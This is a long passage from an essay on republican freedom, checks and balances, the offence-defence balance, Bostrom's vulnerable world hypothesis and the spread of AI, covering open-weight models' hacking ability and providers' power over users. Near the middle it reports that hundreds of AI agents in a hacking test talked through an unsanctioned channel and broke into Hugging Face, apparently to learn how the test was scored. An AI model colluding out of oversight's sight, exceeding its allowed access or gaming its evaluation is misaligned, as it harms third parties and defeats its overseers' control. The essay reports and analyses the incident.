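Congress behaved much as Levinson and Pildes would have predicted. In February 2025, Trump declared emergencies to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. A 1976 law lets members of Congress force a vote on ending an emergency after a certain number of calendar days. In March, the House majority adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count, so the deadline never came. The House did not vote to end any of these emergencies until February 2026, when six Republicans voted against their party to end the one concerning Canada. Later in 2025, Trump withheld $4.9 billion of foreign aid that Congress had approved. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's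 spending committee, called this illegal, but Congress did nothing, and the Supreme Court let him hold back most of the money while a lawsuit continued.

In February 2026, however, the Court ruled six to three that the emergency law did not allow tariffs at all. Two of the three justices Trump had appointed were in the majority. He announced a new tariff the same day, but under a law that limits it to 150 days unless Congress extends it. State politicians resisted him too. In December 2025, 21 Republicans in the Indiana Senate defied his threat to support challengers against them and joined the Democrats in rejecting an electoral map that would probably have given Republicans two more seats in Congress.

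So Levinson and Pildes seem to be right about Congress and too pessimistic about the courts. Job security may explain much of the difference. Federal judges keep their posts for life, and Madison predicted in *The Federalist 51* that permanent tenure would soon destroy any sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. Members of the House face their party's voters every two years. But judges can't act until somebody brings a case, and the Court ruled against the tariffs only after importers had been paying them for about a year.

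Divided government does not guarantee effective checks either. Balkinization (2020), a constitutional law blog, pointed out that disagreements among Democrats delayed the House's first impeachment inquiry into Trump by many months and narrowed the charges.

Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party more tools for overseeing the government, because its members want to use them. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can already require it to set up a committee of inquiry. American senators in the minority have the filibuster, which is a much blunter tool. In autumn 2025, Democrats used it to block government funding for 43 days, demanding that Congress extend some health insurance subsidies. They settled for the promise of a vote, which they lost, and the subsidies expired.

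### Whom do the vetoes protect?

When independent offices can each veto a bill, they block good bills as well as bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill letting officials mistreat people has a 30 per cent chance of getting past any one office, and a bill protecting workers from their employers' whims has a 60 per cent chance. If four independent offices must all approve, the first bill's chance of passing falls to less than 1 per cent, but the second's also falls, to about 13 per cent. If a disciplined party controls all four offices, they act as one and the chances return to 30 and 60 per cent.

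Whether four vetoes are better than one therefore depends largely on the laws already in force. Blocking a good bill does little harm if those laws protect people well, but it prolongs domination if they leave workers at their employers' mercy.

Ian Shapiro, who devised the case of the playground bully, argues in *Politics Against Domination* (2016) that multiplying vetoes entrenches people who are already powerful. They have the money and contacts to find a friendly committee or court, and a single veto is enough to block a reform. In the example, a lobby that halves the good bill's chances in one office cuts its overall chances from 13 per cent to 6.5. Shapiro would put more trust in majority rule, and in a later essay he favours having two strong parties compete on the policies they would carry out if elected.

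A 2025 essay in Boston Review makes a similar case against the American system. Defenders say that checks and balances protect minorities, but the essay points out that the richest one per cent are a minority too. It also notes that fewer than 5 per cent of the bills introduced in Congress since the Second World War have become law. That figure proves little, because members introduce many bills they do not expect to pass.

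The essay's evidence on health care is better. Doctors and businesses also opposed public insurance in other rich countries, but the United States is the only one without universal coverage. For most of the twentieth century, American opponents could block a bill by winning over a few members of a key committee. White Southern Democrats, who often chaired the two most important committees, had their own reason to block these bills, since federal health programmes might bring federal scrutiny of segregated hospitals.

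The political scientist Ellen Immergut found the same pattern in Europe. In *Health Politics* (1992), she compared Sweden, France and Switzerland, where doctors' organisations all resisted public control of medicine. Swedish governments with a secure majority in parliament could overrule the doctors. In Switzerland, opponents of a law could force a referendum on it, so even threatening one gave them great influence. Sweden ended up with the most public control and Switzerland with the least.

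Courts can also block rules that limit private power. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakery workers to 60 hours a week, because it interfered with the freedom to make contracts. The ruling restrained the state, but employers gained most from it.

But vetoes can also protect the weak once a law favours them. In July 2017, with a Republican president in office, a Republican proposal to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49. Many of those who kept their insurance as a result had little money and no lobbyists of their own.

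A post on the University of Oxford's politics blog asks why republicans worry about domination by majorities but not by the minorities who block them. It notes that the Supreme Court tolerated slavery and then Jim Crow for more than 150 years, while Britain's less constrained Parliament abolished slavery before the United States did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because slaveholders were a powerful voting bloc inside the United States, whereas most of Britain's lived in distant colonies or drew their income from them.

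Pettit replies to this kind of objection that there may be no single popular will for a minority to block. Voters as a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and different electoral rules can then produce different winners. This is a good reason not to treat every election result as the popular will, but it does not make a minority's veto harmless. Although a veto alone does not let anyone impose new laws, employers who already have power over their workers may need only to block laws that would limit it.

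### Radical and moderate division

Pettit concedes that the American system suffers from gridlock, lobbying and extreme polarisation. He blames its "radical" division of power, in which voters elect the president and the legislators separately and legislators can vote as they like. A lobby can sometimes stop a policy by persuading just one legislator.

Pettit defends a "moderate" division instead, with Australia as his example. An Australian prime minister stays in office only while a majority of the lower house supports her, so members of the governing party have to vote together. Voters therefore have a better idea of which policies they are choosing, and a lobby has to win over a whole party or a senior minister. He thinks that lobbying at this level usually becomes public, which forces lobbyists to argue that their proposals would benefit everyone. The courts, the electoral commission,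 the central bank and watchdogs remain independent of the government.

In *The New Separation of Powers*, Ackerman (2000) recommends a similar system, which he calls "constrained parliamentarianism". He points out that when American lawyers drafted a constitution for Japan after the Second World War, they did not include a presidency like their own. The lower house can choose the prime minister and pass a budget over the upper house's objections. The upper house can block ordinary laws unless two-thirds of the lower house vote to override it. A written constitution, a bill of rights and a supreme court limit both houses.

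Research across countries gives the moderate form some support. In a 1998 study of 18 rich democracies, Vicki Birchfield and Markus Crepaz distinguished competitive vetoes, held by separate institutions that can use them against one another, from collective vetoes, held by parties that have to govern together. Income inequality was higher in countries with more competitive vetoes and lower in those with more collective ones. This doesn't show that the vetoes caused the inequality, since rich people in unequal countries may have worked to keep them. In *Safeguarding Democracy* (2017), Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm found that limits on rulers, such as independent courts, consistently helped democracies to survive. Federalism did not, and it made democracies less stable after civil wars.

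A country can therefore keep its courts strong without giving every law four or five chances to fail. In *Compared to What?*, Watkins and Lemieux (2015) judge veto points by whether they oppose domination by both the state and private actors. They find the record of judicial review mixed but probably slightly positive, especially compared with other common vetoes.

Australia itself fits Pettit's account less neatly than he suggests. In May 2010, Kevin Rudd's government announced a new tax on mining profits. The industry spent about A$22 million campaigning against it, and in June Rudd's own party replaced him. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a much weaker tax with the three largest mining companies, and a later government abolished it. The companies had to argue in public, as Pettit would expect, but because power was concentrated in one party, winning that argument was enough to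 change the policy.

The watchdogs can also fail. From 2015, the Australian government used a computer system to reclaim money from people who had received welfare payments. The system assumed that a person's annual income had arrived in equal amounts every fortnight, so it produced false debts for people with irregular work. Pettit lists the administrative appeals tribunal and the ombudsman among the bodies that disperse power in Australia. From 2017, members of the tribunal ruled that such debts had no legal basis, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the department did not bring the question into open court by challenging them. The ombudsman investigated but did not establish that the scheme was unlawful. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.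 By then it had unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

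## When does spreading a dangerous capability reduce freedom?

Courts, elections and strikes work mostly after the event, so they protect people best against harms that someone can still stop or put right. The Australian government, for example, could pay back the money it had wrongly demanded. But some capabilities let one person do irreversible harm to a great many others at once. If such a capability spreads, everyone who has it may be able to hurt everyone else without being able to protect anyone, including themselves.

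Hobbes thought that people without a government were in roughly this position. In *Leviathan*, he argued that they are nearly equal by nature, because even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. He saw this equality as a source of fear. A man whose weaker neighbour could kill him in his sleep cannot make himself safe by growing stronger. His best protection may be to strike first, and his neighbour can reason the same way.

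### Why equal shares may protect nobody

A technology is offence-dominant if, at equal resources, attacking with it is easier or takes fewer resources than defending against it. Let k be the number of units a defender must use to cancel each unit an attacker uses, so that k is above 1 for an offence-dominant technology. Suppose k is 5, and A and B have 100 units each. If A uses 21 on an attack, B needs 105 to stop it, which is more than she has. Redistribution cannot make both of them safe, because each would need at least five times the other's resources.

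If k is below 1, equal shares protect both people from each other and give them some protection against gangs. With k at 0.1, one person can hold off ten equally rich attackers. Coalitions are therefore a mild problem where technology strongly favours defence, but where it favours attack, a person cannot hold off even one equally rich attacker.

That leaves deterrence, which works only if the victim can still retaliate, knows who attacked, and faces an attacker who fears retaliation. Offence-dominant technologies often undermine the first two conditions. In Schmidt's Wild West, the victim is dead before he can respond. Someone who attacks through other people's computers, or spreads a disease whose symptoms take a week to appear, may never be identified. And no threat will stop an attacker who wants to die. Leaving doesn't protect people either if an epidemic can spread to wherever they go.

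Scholars of war have studied the same problem between states. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, complicate this. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need huge arsenals to keep the peace. A very large advantage for attackers makes war likely, but also short and with relatively small losses.

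The moderate case resembles the bleak society Pettit imagined, in which people stay undominated by spending most of what they have on self-protection. The short wars in the model are reassuring only if the weapons do limited damage. A state may recover from quickly losing a province, but a weapon that kills millions on its first use makes even a short war ruinous.

### Counting the holders

Where neither defence nor deterrence works, people depend on every holder choosing not to attack and avoiding terrible mistakes. Suppose each holder independently has a 0.0001 probability of causing a catastrophe each year. The probability that none of N holders causes one in a given year is 0.9999^N, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^N. The last column shows the risk if defences stop nine catastrophes in ten.

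| Holders | Yearly risk | Yearly risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

With 100 holders, the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50% in about 70 years, but with 10,000 equally trustworthy holders and no defences, it does so in about eight months.

The calculation assumes that the holders act independently. If all 10,000 used the same software and a fault in it affected either all of them or none, the yearly risk would fall back to 0.01 per cent, but the fault would cause 10,000 disasters at once.

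It also assumes that every holder is equally dangerous. If the average stays the same, differences between holders raise the risk. In the extreme case, 9,999 holders will never cause a catastrophe and one is certain to cause one within a year. The average is still 0.0001, but the yearly risk is 100 per cent. The one advantage of such differences is that the police can concentrate on finding the most dangerous holders.

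The most doubtful assumption is that each holder's probability of causing a catastrophe stays the same as the number of holders grows. The first holders are usually large organisations that screen their staff, while the ten-thousandth could be anyone, so the average holder probably becomes more dangerous. But more holders may also mean more people working on defence, and in the table, defences that stop nine catastrophes in ten cancel out a tenfold increase in holders. As a rough rule, spreading a capability raises the risk unless the danger from each holder falls at least as fast as the number of holders rises.

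### Lower risk, more domination

By this measure, it is safest for only one party to hold the capability, but that holder could threaten anybody, and nobody could threaten him back. The measure counts risk, the probability that a harm will happen, and omits domination, which is a power that exists whether or not anyone uses it. Even if a monopolist has only a 0.0001 chance of doing harm in any year, everyone else has reason to stay on his good side, as they would with the kindly master.

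Whether spreading a dangerous capability from one holder to 10,000 reduces domination depends partly on who still lacks it. Those people would have 10,000 potential masters instead of one, unless some holders were able and willing to protect them from the rest. Holders who can strike without being identified have impunity, so they dominate each other by Pettit's 1996 definition, but not by MacRae's, under which equals cannot dominate each other, however frightened they are. Even on MacRae's view, though, their equality gains them little, because few people can comfortably look a neighbour in the eye when either could kill the other undetected.

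Someone who holds a dangerous capability in secret can also endanger people without dominating them. To control their choices, he has to make a demand, which can help to identify him. A secret poisoner, for example, endangers a whole town but gives orders to no one. Ransomware gangs lock up an organisation's files and demand payment to release them. They can dominate a hospital for a week because they take payment in cryptocurrency and live where the victim's police can't reach them.

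### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only some glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed by "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who just wanted to see what would happen. Governments might have banned glass and searched people's homes for it.

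Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, or beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have very varied motives. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

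How dangerous a technology is depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If a similar team could make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, since only one team would need to succeed.

Bostrom's argument about numbers is close to the one in the table, but he also explains why deterrence fails. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an act of mass destruction whatever the penalty, which would be more than 8,000 people today. He guesses that persuading half of them to change their minds would cut the risk by just 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need thousands of willing users to devastate civilisation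 or only one.

Limiting a weapon to a few holders does not always keep the peace either. During the Cold War, nuclear submarines helped prevent war because neither superpower could hope to destroy the other's submarines in a first strike. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Even with only two holders, each side would then have had reason to attack out of fear that the other was about to, as in the Wild West case.

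Bostrom argues that states would need both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance to protect a vulnerable world. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors. He calculated that this would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government might never allow anyone to try a better system. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

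On the republican view, a dangerous technology can reduce freedom even if nobody ever uses it, because people who fear 10,000 neighbours may accept a state that can watch them all. A state that hears every conversation can stop its citizens from organising against it. Bostrom also considers building such a surveillance system early and leaving most of it switched off. By Pettit's reasoning, the government would dominate its citizens from the day it installed the system, unless they controlled the switch.

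The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) bases the argument partly on the lack of any clear long-run trend in deaths from conflict, despite enormous changes in weapons.

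*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that death rates are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. Two countries may avoid war for decades because their weapons are so destructive, so death rates can be low even when an attack would be devastating. Hanson and Tabarrok do show that people have often predicted more vulnerability than arrived, but their evidence is weaker for a technology that would need to go wrong only once to cause a disaster.

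### How the balance changes as both sides invest

A technology that favours attackers at first may not always do so. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in which extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

As an example from software, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equally good tools. The attacker can use any flaw he finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 1 per cent of the flaws, the attacker can expect to have about one that works. If each finds half, he can expect 25. If each finds 99 per cent, he is back to about one, and if both find everything, he has none. Better tools first make the program much less safe, then safer, although neither side ever has an advantage.

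AI that makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws could therefore make software less secure at first and more secure later. But the example assumes that the number of flaws is limited, that programmers don't keep adding new ones, and that everyone installs repairs immediately.

Many specialists object to treating the balance between attack and defence as a property of the technology. A Cato Institute article argues that no evidence supports the common belief that attack is the best course in cyber security, and that scholars have become confused about how to measure the balance. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that the balance depends on the two opponents and on how well their organisations manage complicated technology. She estimated that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably cost its creators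 much more than it cost Iran.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 supports her point. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. Organisations that had installed the patch were largely safe, but the attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England. k was therefore low for a well-run bank and high for a hospital with old machines, although both faced the same software.

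A government can therefore make a capability safer to spread by making its likely targets more secure. It has to do this before the capability arrives, but the organisations that are slowest to improve their security are often the ones people depend on most.

### AI and hacking

AI has tested these arguments most directly in computer hacking. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's continuing permission. Publishing such a model increases the number of potential holders from one company to everyone with suitable computers, and nobody can reduce it again. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that users can remove the safeguards and that the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model.

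AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured how soon dangerous abilities reach these users. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, for about half the cost. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

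The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test shows what the models can do against a poorly protected target. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) used a different method. They scored models on an index of hacking ability and found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched what the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. This lag is somewhat longer than the general lag of about four months that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for the first part of the year. The two estimates for hacking come from different tests of different models,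 so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to spread general ability without spreading the dangerous part. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed attack material from the model's training before releasing the weights, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81. The model's predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account unusually frank but pointed out that outsiders could not check the figures until it published the weights.

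After Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI tested it on three new and better-protected networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that the American developer Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Removing attack material may have given defenders a little time, but much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from general skill at programming and at carrying out long tasks. A developer cannot easily remove that skill and still have a model worth releasing.

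Keeping models closed did not prevent an attack in July 2026, when agents that the American developer OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

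OpenAI would be one holder in the many-holders calculation. But the company contained hundreds of agents that could act against its wishes, and they persuaded or copied one another instead of acting independently. A monopoly lowers the risk only to the extent that the monopolist controls what it owns. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defence during the break-in. An openly available model therefore helped the victim of an attack that came from a company that kept its models to itself. One incident cannot settle which arrangement is safer, but this one is evidence against assuming that a capability is safe whenever few hold it.

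### Repairing software faster than others can attack it

The same models also help defenders find flaws to repair. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025. TechSpot's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* reports that a stronger model, Claude Mythos, later found many more. Bobby Holley of Mozilla argues that once defenders can search their own code cheaply, the advantage shifts towards them, even if attackers eventually get the same tools. This is what Garfinkel and Dafoe would expect at high levels of investment.

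A software patch protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. According to The Decoder, the first took less than an hour and was ready 18 days before Mozilla released the patched browser. Anthropic's publicly available models built only one or two working attacks.

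Openly available models soon caught up. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers may sometimes not need the repair. A developer quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, found that his AI agents could work out a flaw from a rough idea of it.

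These results are bad for defenders, but defenders can partly fix the problem. Mozilla could shorten the 18-day delay by publishing and shipping repairs at the same time, and browsers can install updates automatically. Shortening the delay is much harder for a hospital scanner or a water company's pumps. So better AI for both attackers and defenders probably helps users of well-maintained software and harms everybody who depends on poorly maintained software.

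Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become openly available in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected open models to speed up an existing problem rather than create a new kind of problem. He also points out that a working attack on a browser is only one of several steps an attacker has to get right.

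By the time he wrote the second article, a spate of serious flaws had been found in widely used software, and people had begun to call the month "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. So far, the evidence favours him over those who predicted immediate disaster. But only a few months have passed, and the number of attackers with both the tools and the patience to use them may still be growing.

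### Why biology may be different

A vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a software update does. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, but no country approved a fully tested vaccine until December, 11 months later. There are also too many possible diseases for defenders to find them all, so the argument that heavy investment eventually favours defence is weaker in biology.

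The evidence on whether AI helps people cause such harm is mixed. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on average on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. But answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work. That summer, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out a series of virology tasks, and randomly chose which of them could use AI as well as the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it, a difference chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but chance could explain that too.

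The trial suggests that the need for manual skill still limited how many people had the capability in 2025. It is weak evidence about 2026, because models have improved a great deal and people have become better at using them. Refusals offer no second barrier once a model is openly available. The Next Web reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking. SaferAI also found that it refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks it was given.

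Bostrom suggests a way to limit the danger without limiting what people know. Building a virus from scratch requires made-to-order DNA, which a few closely monitored companies could supply so that people wouldn't need their own DNA synthesis machines. Many suppliers already check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the checking software often missed them. The software's makers then updated it, and it caught about 97 per cent of the most worrying designs.

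Here defenders could issue a repair quickly because they had to change a few companies' software instead of billions of people's immune systems. A public authority that regulated the suppliers would have much less power over ordinary people than one that monitored all their conversations. But a buyer turned away by one supplier can try another, possibly abroad, so these checks protect people only if nearly every supplier makes them.

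## How widely can advanced AI be spread, and is access power?

Most people want AI for writing, programming, research and advice, and few want it for hacking browsers or building viruses. If everyone had it, people with little power might be better able to stand up to those with more. But "spreading AI" can mean at least four things: letting people use a model on a company's computers, letting them download its weights (the trained parameters), giving them enough computing power to run many copies, or enabling them to train new models. More than a billion people already use AI models, but only a handful of companies can train one of the best.

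### Use, weights, hardware and training

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and answers questions over the internet. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

AI is also getting much cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

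Roodman and Bye warn that such tests are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. If he is right, customers who rely on low prices also rely on investors' willingness to keep losing money.

The public cannot use the best models, because developers test models before releasing them and keep some back for longer. One such model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was far better at building attacks on Firefox than the company's public models.

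Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the best ones trail the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that because nobody published a better open model.

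The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, estimated it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model for questions they have seen, so public scores may overstate the ability of open models. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

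Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes expensive hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 Nvidia H100s, chips that many AI data centres use.

A few companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Since 2022, the United States has received 72 per cent of the total and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The machines are less concentrated by site than by owner. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 of the largest sites, some unfinished, account for roughly 27 per cent of capacity.

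OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these large owners for almost all their computing power, as Epoch AI points out, but that may change. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts the two companies will control most of the available capacity by 2028. He expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, he thinks that half would provide more computing power than everything installed earlier. This is one analyst's forecast, but it shows how quickly new purchases could change who holds the most computing power.

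The ability to train the best models is rarer still. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division among the top developers, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot are not far behind.

Smaller organisations can still train useful models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori-language speech models, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the training data. Most open releases come with much less information. Mozilla examined 16 notable ones and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

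People who download models still depend on the few organisations that train them. Nobody can take back the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have, but Moonshot can decline to publish its successor, and the old copies would probably be far out of date within a year.

### What a provider can take back

A provider's refusal matters more when the customer badly needs the product, as with Pettit's pharmacist. Someone who uses a model to plan dinners loses little if the provider closes her account, but a firm that has dismissed its accountants and given their work to the model may go out of business within a month.

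A customer whose access can be withdrawn has a useful tool but no secure power against the provider. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that this dependence could become widespread because firms will need AI to produce almost everything else. AI companies could then harm firms they disliked by denying them access, or cut off a whole country, which would be equivalent to a national strike. A government might also order a company to withdraw a model.

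A provider can also make a service worse without closing anyone's account. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which the company could secretly degrade a model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems on those answers. Unlike a customer who loses her account, one who secretly receives worse answers may not know to look elsewhere. She may blame the model or herself, and she cannot punish the company for something she has not noticed.

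Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it, so it could not act with complete impunity. But Konwinski's main complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He accepts that many people who run these companies are thoughtful, but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system," which is the same objection a republican would make to a kindly master.

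Dependence can also change how people behave even when the provider does nothing. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted adverts might give away the surprise. A firm that discusses its plans with a hosted model has more to hide, especially if the provider sells a competing product.

Raschka's figures suggest a rough limit on the provider's power, because the lag measures part of what a customer loses by leaving. If Anthropic had cut off a customer on 3 December 2026, she could have switched to a model about as good as the best one on sale in early September. If she could not use a Chinese model, Ergo would have put her back to the level of early June. This setback would be ruinous only if her rivals' newer models gave them a decisive advantage or if switching itself cost too much. Another closed provider might leave her less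 far behind, if it accepted her.

She would probably have to run Kimi on rented machines, and their owner could close her account too. But several companies can host the same open model, so she could change host without changing model. Moonshot's own customers also had reason to want other hosts. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it was short of computing power. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to offer the model on their own machines.

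Open weights can replace a single provider that controls access to a model with several competing hosts, which is the protection Taylor hopes for from markets. That protection is weaker if the hosts all rent their hardware from the same few owners. Users are safer if they own both the weights and the machine. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. No provider can switch the model off remotely, although it is far less capable than a frontier model.

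Even so, secure use of a model removes only one way a provider can interfere with someone. It does not give her enough power to resist everything else a large company might do.

### One copy against a million

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing power produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A large company might therefore be able to run a million copies of a model while one of its customers runs a single copy.

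Suppose a company charges a tenant an unlawful fee. Both use the same AI model, but the tenant has one copy and the company has a million. How much the extra copies help the company depends on what they can do.

Suppose a tenant with one copy of an AI and a company with a million copies are both looking for the best legal argument, and each copy independently has an even chance of finding it. The tenant's copy will find it half the time. Ten copies would find it 99.9 per cent of the time, so the company's other 999,990 copies add almost nothing for this task.

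Some evidence suggests that large groups of agents have diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents help people solve many problems faster but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. He points out that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. He adds that there is little experimental data so far and that the pattern may change.

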